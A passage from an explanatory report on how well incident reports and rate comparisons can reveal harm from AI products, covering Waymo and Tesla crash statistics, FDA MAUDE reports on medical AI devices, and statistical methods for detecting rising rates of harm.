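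Reporters also sometimes file reports under the wrong product. *Device Failures and Adverse Events Associated With Rhinolaryngoscopes* searched MAUDE for reports on instruments used to examine the nose and throat, and had to remove a small share that were about instruments for examining the bladder and joints. Such mistakes could matter more for an AI device with only two or three reports, because one misfiled report would change the total substantially.

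Late reports can create a false increase in events. If a company finds 1,000 old events and reports them all in one month, a chart of reports by filing date will show a surge that month, even if the product has become safer. BD's review of old service records and Tesla's batch of late crash reports could both have had this effect. An analyst can avoid it by counting events by the date they happened, but only if the reports include that date.

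## Studies that compare rates of harm

To compare the safety of two products, researchers need rates of harm rather than counts of reports, and must count the same kinds of event under similar conditions. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its safety with that of human drivers reasonably fairly. Comparisons are much weaker for driver assistance, and very few exist for medical AI.

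### From counts to a fair comparison

Suppose robotaxi company A reports 60 injury crashes in a year and company B reports 20. A's cars drove 100 million miles and B's drove 10 million, so A had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles and B had 2. A reported three times as many injury crashes as B, but its rate was less than a third of B's.

Company B may still be no worse than company A. Suppose B counts everyone who complains of pain, while A counts only people who needed treatment. If half of B's injury crashes involve only complaints of pain, B's rate under A's definition falls from 2 to 1 per million miles. The rest of the difference could come from where the companies drive. Suppose both have 0.4 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 1.2 downtown. If A drives a quarter of its miles downtown and B drives three-quarters of its miles there, A will average 0.6 and B will average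 1, although they are equally safe in each area.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that per-mile comparisons in published studies are valid only if the human benchmark also matches the places and conditions in which the automated cars drive.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also depend on whether the human baseline counts crashes or crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is the right benchmark because a robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, which counts a collision between two cars only once. Against a baseline of that kind, a robotaxi fleet that crashed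 as often as human drivers would appear to crash about 75 percent more often.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The figures below, from Waymo's website, exclude freeways and count crashes regardless of fault.

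| Most serious outcome counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row is based on about 182 Waymo crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between roughly 79 and 85 percent. The last row is based on only three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the range is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent. The count of three could also be too low, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it records the severity as unknown when it cannot get the report in time.

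Waymo makes two main adjustments to the human figures. First, it raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities. Second, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are generally more frequent in dense areas.

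### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing minor robotaxi crashes instead of adding unreported human crashes. They read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

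This left 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent (68 to 89).

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
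| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −81% | −82% |
| Waymo, San Francisco only | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human, San Francisco only | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Difference, San Francisco only | about −75% | −90% |

The two analyses found almost identical overall reductions, but from different underlying rates. Waymo's rate and the human rate are both more than twice as high in the company's analysis as in the one by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rate is probably higher in large part because the company's analysis includes injuries too minor for most people to report. The human rate for San Francisco is five times as high, and the correction for underreporting explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including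 Oakland. They also found that California's crash records often lacked coordinates.

Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but it depends more on adjustments. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison of Waymo's higher figure for its own cars, 0.67, with the lower human figure, 1.49, Waymo would have 55 percent fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS study's analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the accounts of its crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

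In the study, Waymo's crashes of reportable severity nearly tripled, from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024. Its driverless mileage more than quadrupled, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. The fall could be due to chance because there were so few crashes in 2023, but the rise in the number of crashes is not evidence that the cars became more dangerous.

The mix of crash types can mislead in the same way. Waymo has 48 percent fewer rear-end collisions per mile than the human benchmark. They still make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's, because its rates for other crash types are even further below the benchmark. Someone who read only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that Waymo has a special problem with rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so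 it draws no conclusions about rates.

In most of these collisions, someone else hits the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo and two in which a Waymo hit the other vehicle.

### Objections to the robotaxi results

In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that several researchers were not convinced by Waymo's safety claims. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly answers his complaint, but some of the other objections remain.

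Liu also pointed out that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both comparisons exclude freeways but still include fast city roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 or lower, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Low speeds make injuries less severe, so this objection matters most for the 95 percent reduction in serious injuries. Differences in time of day may bias the comparisons against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more late at night, when human crash rates are generally higher, a benchmark that isn't adjusted for time of day is too low. Waymo says it lacks the human mileage data to make this adjustment, though it has recently studied how crash risk varies with time and location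 (Awan 2026, *Waymo research*).

Phil Koopman raised the problem that empty robotaxis, which account for around half of Waymo's mileage in California, have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that it has an equally large reduction in air bag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo. This is a convincing answer for crashes per mile, but passengers care about the risk of a trip, and a robotaxi has to drive extra miles to reach them. If half of its miles are empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger is double the published rate. Its advantage over someone driving a private car then falls from 82 percent to about 64 percent, ignoring any empty miles in private cars.

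The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

It is hard to say which drivers should set the safety standard for Waymo. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with researchers at Hunter College, argues for comparing robotaxis with the professional drivers they would replace. It originally found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. That figure came from three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 for-hire crashes in New York, so a change in the definition of a serious crash could reverse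 the result. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers retracted the safety analysis after finding discrepancies in the city's data and its definitions of serious crashes.

Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths. By January 2026 they had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Zipper notes that they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this rate is higher than the national average. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), or 1.4 deaths over the same distance. But two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one-sixth to five times the national average. Raifman's comparison also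 mixes units, because it counts each Waymo car's involvement in a fatal crash, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

### Insurance studies of Level 2 systems

Outside researchers usually do not know how many miles people drive with Level 2 driver assistance on, but they can compare cars that have the system with similar cars that do not. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, does this with claims from insurers that cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to Work Truck.

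In HLDI's results for BMW and Mini cars, automatic emergency braking alone was associated with 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*. The reduction was 25 percent in cars that also had distance-keeping cruise control. It was almost the same in cars that had lane centering as well, which makes the package a Level 2 system.

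Insurance claims do not show what kind of road a crash happened on. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, concentrating on types that Level 2 systems might prevent, such as those in which a car drifts out of its lane. Nissan Rogues with Level 2 had fewer of these crashes on freeways than Rogues with simpler features. However, they also had fewer on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, so the difference probably came at least partly from something else, such as other equipment or the kind of person who buys the more expensive version. BMWs with Level 2 did not have significantly fewer of these crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone.

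David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", according to IIHS (2024). The evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because a real benefit could be too small to detect. If drivers use a system for 10 percent of their miles and it halves their crashes during those miles, total crashes fall by only 5 percent. The cars studied were also five to 11 years old, and HLDI accepts that newer systems may work better, according to *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes*. The results also do not suggest that partial automation makes cars more dangerous on average.

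Comparing rates of harm can detect a benefit when a feature works often enough. HLDI found lower claim rates for model year 2015 to 2023 Mazdas with crash avoidance features, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). Automatic braking in reverse helped a great deal because it prevents many of the minor parking lot collisions that make up most claims, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*.

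### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla knows how far its customers drive with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, so it can calculate a rate that outsiders cannot. Its chief financial officer reportedly described a car using FSD as "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Senator Markey's office, drawing on a Reuters investigation, argued in June 2026 that the comparisons behind such claims favor Tesla in several ways:

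- Tesla counted its own crashes with an air bag deployment but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are much older on average and have fewer modern safety features.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30.
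- It relies on data sent by the car, which may never arrive after a severe crash.

The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose air bags deploy in half of tow-away crashes, newer cars of any make have 30 percent fewer serious crashes, and Tesla misses 10 percent of its own crashes. FSD would then appear to have 68.5 percent fewer crashes (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) even if it made no difference. With these invented percentages, the first error alone would make equally safe cars look twice as safe.

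The five-second window probably matters less than the air bag mismatch, though 12 of the 55 crashes that NHTSA linked to an accidental shutdown of Autopilot's steering happened at least five seconds after the shutdown.

Road type could bias the result in either direction. Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and if they use it mostly on easy highway drives, its crash rate will look low for that reason alone. They also take over when FSD makes a mistake, so a low rate reflects the system and an attentive driver together and is not evidence that FSD could drive safely alone.

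Tesla concedes in its safety report that the report may omit some events because of missing data. The senators' other objections do not prove that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla could test its claim much better by comparing crashes of the same severity in the same Tesla models, on the same types of road, with FSD on and off.

Tesla files most of the Level 2 crash reports and advertises one of the lowest crash rates, but neither the number of reports nor the advertised rate is good evidence of how safe its system is.

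### Medical AI

Companies rarely publish how many scans their software has processed. Even if they did, the rate of reports per scan would be hard to interpret, because a trauma center's patients are more likely to be seriously hurt than a suburban clinic's, whatever software each uses.

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. Investigators randomly assign similar patients or clinics to care with or without the AI, then count the same outcomes in both groups. Lunde (2026) looked for such evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025.

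| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde linked devices to entries in a trial registry and a database of medical papers. The search could have missed studies that did not name the product, so the true number may be higher than three. But it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that very few studies have measured how these devices affect patients. Many other devices have had some kind of clinical study, but a study can show that software labels scans correctly without showing that patients recover better. Counting wrong outputs is also no substitute for measuring patient outcomes. In Kenya, the language model made harmful recommendations, but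 treatment failure did not differ significantly. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients.

Incident reports can also give the wrong impression of software that helps patients on balance. The program that looks for brain bleeds, described earlier, would be an example if 40 percent of patients were disabled after a prompt reading and 50 percent after a delay. Without the program, 200 of 500 patients with a bleed would wait too long, and 220 of the 500 would be disabled. With it, only the 50 patients whose bleeds it missed would wait too long, and 205 of the 500 would be disabled, 15 fewer. About five of the patients it missed would be disabled because of the delay, and their cases might lead to reports, but nobody would file a report about a patient who recovered and would have been disabled without the program.

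### A good average can hide a defect

The five patients in that example still matter, particularly if the program misses their bleeds for a reason its maker could fix. An average rate cannot reveal such a reason. If a software fault had caused ten more injury crashes among Waymo's cars, the company's advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82 to 81 percent.

Some dangerous behavior does not affect the crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. A car that does this usually hits nobody, so the behavior can continue for months without adding to the crash count. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the IIHS study also leaves out cars that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles.

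Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a flawed software update might have caused the school bus problem. Waymo did not address this directly but told Zipper that it rigorously tests every major update. Koopman has proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update, so that safe miles under old software do not count as evidence for the new version. But each new version would then start with few miles, so its crash rate would be very uncertain when a new fault was most likely to appear.

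## Whether a rising rate of harm would be noticed early

Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and learns of nearly every crash, but it still needs millions of miles of driving to find out whether a software update has made them more dangerous. Regulators of AI-enabled medical devices have much less information. The rate of a rare injury could double, and the reports they receive might not show it for ten years. Regulators can notice a problem much sooner when a product fails in a new and recognizable way, because a few reports may then be enough.

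### How many reports it takes to see a rise

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals use a program a million times a year, it seriously harms one patient in every 100,000 uses, and hospitals report a tenth of those harms. The program would seriously harm about ten patients a year, and the FDA would receive an average of one report a year. Two reports in one year would be weak evidence that the rate of harm had risen, because chance alone would produce two or more in about one year out of four.

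An analyst can wait for more reports before judging. Let b be the number of reports expected over some period at the old rate. Chance typically moves such a count up or down by about √b, so an analyst who raises an alarm only above b + 1.645√b has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the rate of harm has risen by a factor of k, the expected count is kb, and the actual count will exceed kb − 0.842√(kb) about 80 percent of the time. Setting the two expressions equal gives the baseline count at which the analyst has an 80 percent chance of catching the rise:

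b = ((1.645 + 0.842√k) / (k − 1))²

The formula is slightly optimistic, so the table also gives exact figures from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The waiting times use the exact figures.

| Rise in the rate of harm | Baseline reports needed, by formula | Baseline reports needed, exact | Wait at one report a year | Wait if hospitals reported every harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
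| Tenfold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Double | 8 | 9 to 10 | About 10 years | About 1 year |
| 50 percent | 29 | 30 | 30 years | 3 years |
| 20 percent | 165 | 168 | About 170 years | About 17 years |

To detect a doubling in the rate of harm, the analyst would count reports over ten years, expecting 10 if the rate had not changed, and raise the alarm at 16. With an unchanged rate, there would be 16 or more reports only about 5 percent of the time. If the rate had doubled at the start of the period, the count would reach 16 about 84 percent of the time, but by the end of the ten years the program would have harmed about 200 patients instead of 100. If hospitals reported every harm, the analyst could reach the same conclusion after one year and about ten extra injuries.

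Researchers have found reports for only about one in twenty AI devices, so most generate far less than one report a year. The formula also underestimates the waits because it treats the old rate as known. If the analyst has to estimate that rate from a period before the rise as long as the one after it, detecting a doubling takes about 19 baseline reports. At a baseline of one report a year, that means 19 years of reports from before the rise and 19 years from after it.

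If the FDA tested all 1,614 entries on its AI list every year, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, it could get about 80 false alarms a year. Cutting that chance to 0.1 percent would leave one or two, but by the formula, detecting a doubling would then take about 18 baseline reports instead of 8.

### Rises that have nothing to do with harm

The calculation assumes that exposure and the reporting fraction stay the same, but a rise in either can look like a rise in harm. A fall in reporting can also hide a rise in harm. If the program harmed patients twice as often, but hospitals had grown used to its mistakes and reported half as large a share of them, the FDA would still receive one report a year.

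Differences in reporting can be very large. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses unnecessary shocks from two kinds of implanted defibrillator, one with its wire under the skin and one with wires threaded through a vein into the heart. Reports in MAUDE suggest that 3.5 percent of the first kind and 0.2 percent of the second give such shocks, but a trial and large registries found similar rates for the two. The commentary attributes much of the gap in MAUDE to clinicians being more likely to report problems they are unsure how to manage. Clinicians may also be unsure how to manage problems with a new AI product, and report them less as they get used to it.

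A regulator that acts on such counts can reach the wrong conclusion. Lagakos and DuMouchel (2006) describe an example in *Questions and Methods in Surveillance Programs*. In 2003, after receiving a number of reports about a drug-coated stent, the FDA warned doctors that patients with the stent might have more blood clots than those with bare metal stents. A year later, follow-up data from a patient registry showed that the clot rate was within the range expected for any stent, and the FDA reversed its conclusion.

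Unlike medical AI, Level 2 driver assistance generates plenty of reports. NHTSA expects about 3,700 a year, or ten a day. At that pace, a 20 percent rise would be distinguishable from chance in less than three weeks. But without mileage figures, even perfect crash reporting would not show whether the systems had become more dangerous.

### Comparing one product's reports with another's

One way around the missing exposure data is disproportionality analysis, which ignores the total number of reports and compares what they are about. If reports on one product mention a problem much more often than reports on similar products do, that may be a signal. The FDA uses this method on its larger databases of safety reports.

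In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) tried it on Australian reports about pelvic mesh, an implant used to treat prolapse and incontinence in women. Australia withdrew the mesh for prolapse in November 2017 after some patients suffered severe chronic pain and other complications. The reports were free text, so the team used software to identify those about pain. By the end of 2014 the counts were as follows.

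| | Pain reports | Other reports | Total | Share about pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh | 26 | 19 | 45 | 58% |
| Hernia mesh | 4 | 27 | 31 | 13% |

Dividing 58 percent by 13 percent gives a proportional reporting ratio of about 4.5. A common rule in drug safety, also used in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, is to flag a ratio of at least 2 if there are at least three reports and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The pelvic mesh figures meet the rule's conditions, with a chi-square of about 15. Three months earlier, the ratio was 2.8 but the chi-square was 3.3, so the rule would not have flagged it.

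Kelly and colleagues used stricter methods that account for repeated testing. They found a signal in the third or fourth quarter of 2014, depending on the settings. This was about three years before the withdrawal, but 16 years after Australia approved its first pelvic mesh. The team also knew in advance which product had caused problems, and chose to track pain because it was the most frequent complaint in the reports.

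The ratio does not respond to a general rise in reports. If pelvic mesh had produced twice as many reports of every kind, 52 out of 90 would have been about pain and the ratio would still have been 4.5. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. When Kelly and colleagues compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh, the timing of the signal was stable, but when they compared it with all other devices, the timing varied widely. An AI program may have few similar products to compare it with. If all the programs that look for brain bleeds miss the same kind of bleed, comparing them with one another will not reveal the problem.

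Another product's reports can also hide a signal. *Safety of BRAF+MEK Inhibitor Combinations*, a study of cancer drugs, describes this as masking. In an invented example, 6 of a program's 10 reports are about wrong results, as are 640 of the 1,000 reports in the comparison group. The ratio of the two proportions is just under 1, so the program doesn't look unusual. But 600 of those 640 reports come from a single laboratory instrument, which has no other reports. Without the instrument, wrong results make up 40 of the comparison group's 400 reports, and the ratio rises to 6. This could easily happen with AI devices, because one bioMérieux instrument accounts for a third of the reports that Babic and colleagues found, and most of that instrument's reports are about wrong identifications.

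Some products have too few reports to calculate a ratio. Kelly and colleagues could start testing only once every cell of the table contained at least one report. The FDA warns that a lack of disproportionality does not rule out a safety problem. A high ratio does not prove that there is one, either. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on drug safety, cautions that the ratio depends as much on how people report as on the drug itself.

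### Watching the reports over time

Regulators check a product again as new reports arrive, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests each year's reports separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 40 percent.

Sequential tests deal with this by setting a limit in advance for the whole monitoring period. At each look, the analyst calculates how much better the reports fit a raised rate than an unchanged one, and raises an alarm only if the result passes the limit. This usually delays the alarm somewhat.

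Kelly and colleagues measured this trade-off between false alarms and late detection. They pooled all the mesh reports and randomly labeled them "A" or "B" 1,000 times, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sequential test called maxSPRT gave a false alarm in less than 0.5 percent of these runs, compared with 4.9 percent for the proportional reporting ratio and 3.3 percent for a Bayesian method, even though the team had adjusted both for repeated looks at the data. In a separate simulation of the pelvic mesh data, the team allowed for mistakes in how the software had sorted the reports. The sequential test detected the pain signal later than the original detection date in 17 percent of runs, compared with less than 2 percent for the other two methods.

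Analysts can also look for a lasting change in the monthly count for a single product. They subtract the overall average from each month's count and keep a running total of the differences, known as a cumulative sum. For monthly counts of 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6, the average is 4 and the running totals are −2, −4, −6, −4, −2 and 0. The total starts rising after the third month, which indicates that the count changed in the fourth. To test whether chance could explain the change, analysts use a computer to shuffle the months many times and check how often the running total varies as widely.

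*Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* (Takahashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Japanese reports of endoleak, in which blood leaks past a stent graft that surgeons have placed to repair the aorta. Monthly reports averaged 39 before April 2015 and 84 from then on. The Japanese regulator issued an alert in July 2017, more than two years after the change.

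However, the method would not have given two years' warning. It placed the change in April 2015 only by using an overall average that included every month up to September 2022. When the analysis used only the data available at each date, the confidence level for a change first passed the 90 percent threshold in July 2008, the fourth month of data, but fell to zero a month later. It passed 90 percent again in April 2016, 15 months before the alert, and stayed above it from September 2016. When the team grouped the same reports by quarter, confidence did not pass 90 percent until early 2018, after the alert.

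Takahashi and colleagues do not claim to have detected the problem before the regulator, since an alert comes only after experts have reviewed the evidence. Cumulative sums of report counts also do not correct for exposure. Monthly reports of all malfunctions in these grafts rose about thirteenfold over the study period, while reports of endoleaks rose about ninefold, so growing use or better reporting probably explains at least part of the increase.

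### A test on MAUDE

*Disproportionality analysis for signal detection of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator-related adverse events* (Duggirala and colleagues, 2012) tested whether MAUDE could have given an earlier warning about Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some leads fractured, and patients received unnecessary shocks. The FDA learned of the problem in January 2007, and Medtronic withdrew the lead that October.

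Duggirala and colleagues analyzed the 2006 reports on the 11 most-reported lead brands. For each brand and problem, they calculated the ratio of actual to expected reports, using a method that discounts ratios based on only a few reports. Sprint Fidelis had the highest ratios for both fractures and inappropriate shocks. The researchers concluded that the FDA would have seen the signal earlier if it had run this analysis at the time.

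An analysis of 2006 reports could have alerted the FDA at most a year before January 2007, and perhaps only a few weeks before if it needed the full year's data. The withdrawal came nine months after the FDA became aware, and an earlier signal would not necessarily have shortened that delay. Because the researchers started from a known defect, their result is not evidence of how many harmless products the same method would have flagged.

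Sprint Fidelis was also a favorable case for MAUDE, because a broken wire is easy to recognize and has its own name in the records, and Fidelis had enough reports to rank among the top brands. There appears to be no similar test on an AI-enabled device. In the data from Ren and colleagues, half of the recalled AI devices had no entry in either MAUDE or the European notices, so no statistical method could have found a signal for them in those sources.

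### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Detecting a rise in harm is closely related to working out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that distance using the 2013 American traffic death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark.

The simplest case is a fleet that has never killed anyone. If the true chance of a death in any given mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than F, the fleet must drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

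n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For a rare event this is very close to 3/F, which here gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a rate to within 20 percent and to show that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
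| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a rate 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo's larger robotaxi fleet drove roughly 220 million miles without a human driver in the 18 months to June 2026. Even at that rate, it would take about 75 years to cover 11 billion miles.

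Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance in the first row, but that distance is enough to prove that Waymo matches the human death rate only if there are no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, and with two deaths the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the true required distances are higher still, because the human rate is an estimate and keeps changing.

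By the rule of 3/F, a lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety in medicine. If hospitals use a program a million times in a year and report a tenth of serious harms, a year without any reports is compatible with up to three serious harms per 100,000 uses, which is three times the rate in the earlier example.

Injury crashes are common enough for Waymo to notice a large change quickly. If its current rate of 0.67 per million miles doubled, Waymo would be able to detect the change after about 14 million miles, or five weeks at its recent pace. Detecting a 20 percent rise would take about 250 million miles, or 20 months.

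A fault that affects only one kind of crash would take longer to detect. About 15 of Waymo's 182 or so injury crashes were collisions with another vehicle at an intersection. If a software update doubled those, the total would rise by only 8 percent, and an analyst tracking only the total would need about 1.4 billion miles of driving to be reasonably sure of detecting the increase. Counting intersection crashes separately would reduce that to about 170 million miles, though testing every type of crash separately would produce more false alarms. Waymo could find the fault much sooner by examining individual crashes, if the fault left a recognizable trace in them.

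### Errors that only a group of patients can show

Some medical AI errors leave no such trace, as in the earlier example from Babic and colleagues, where a program gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have.

Comparing predictions with outcomes makes the fault obvious, though. A program with accurate probabilities would have been right about 80 of the 100 patients, give or take about four. Even ten patients could be enough. If the program gave each an 80 percent chance of being ill and its predictions were accurate, the probability that three or fewer were ill would be less than one in a thousand. But the comparison requires results for patients who came to no harm, and adverse event databases don't include them.

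A program can also start out accurate and get worse, which is called performance drift. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In concept drift, the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome changes, for instance when a hospital manages its queue for intensive care with a tool tested on general admissions. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes while that relationship stays the same. Their example is a glucose monitor developed using data from obese younger men and then used by older men who are not obese. Neither change is an adverse event, so neither can be recorded in MAUDE.

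A gradual rise in errors is hard to see, even with complete data, if the analyst compares each year only with the one before. For example, a program that looks for brain bleeds in hospitals with 500 bleeds a year might miss 50 in the first year, then 55, 60 and 65 in the next three. A yearly count of this size typically varies by about seven by chance, so an increase of five from one year to the next would not stand out.

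Comparing every year with the original 50 works better. The total excess is 5 after one year, 15 after two and 30 after three. Over three years, an excess of about 20 is enough to raise an alarm at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so the analyst would catch the drift in the third year. With reports alone, the drift would probably go unnoticed. If hospitals reported one miss in a hundred, the FDA would receive about one report every two years at the start and about two every three years by the end.

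### Distinctive failures and common harms

Lagakos and DuMouchel distinguish events that clearly come from a device, such as the fracture of an ear implant, from events that can also happen without it, such as meningitis in someone with that implant. An analyst can investigate fractures by looking only at people who have the implant, but to investigate meningitis, the analyst also has to know how often similar people without the implant get it.

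A distinctive failure normally produces almost no reports, so a few are enough to show that something has changed. Suppose a scan viewer would normally produce one report in a hundred years of showing doctors another patient's images. If two hospitals report this in the same year, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in 20,000, and the FDA does not need to know how many scans the viewer has processed. Four similar crashes were enough for NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility.

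A fault can also stand out at one hospital while barely changing the national miss rate. Suppose an update made the bleed program miss every bleed at a hospital with an unusual scanner. If the hospital saw one bleed a week, the program would miss four in a row within a month. For a program that normally misses one bleed in ten, the chance of missing four in a row is 1 in 10,000. But if the hospital accounted for 1 percent of the program's use, the national miss rate would rise only from 10 to 10.9 percent. The FDA would be unlikely to learn of the fault unless staff at that hospital noticed the pattern and reported it.

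Small rises in a common harm are the hardest to detect. In the earlier example, the bleed program reads 10,000 scans and misses 50 of the 500 bleeds, and 205 patients are disabled. If a change of scanners raises the number of misses by 20 percent, to 60, the number of disabled patients will rise only to 206.

No doctor could pick out the extra patient. Even a researcher with a complete record of disabled patients would need about 13 million scans to detect the rise. Counting missed bleeds instead would reduce that to about 34,000 scans, but the researcher would have to check the program's answer on each scan against the patient's final diagnosis.

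## Active monitoring and reporting duties elsewhere

A hospital that uses software to look for brain bleeds already stores most of the data needed to measure how often the software misses one. The software records a result for every scan, a radiologist writes a report on the same scan, and later records show the patient's diagnosis. Anyone who compares these records can find misses that nobody reported. The records also show how many scans the software analyzed, which adverse event reports do not.

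### Checking AI outputs against later diagnoses

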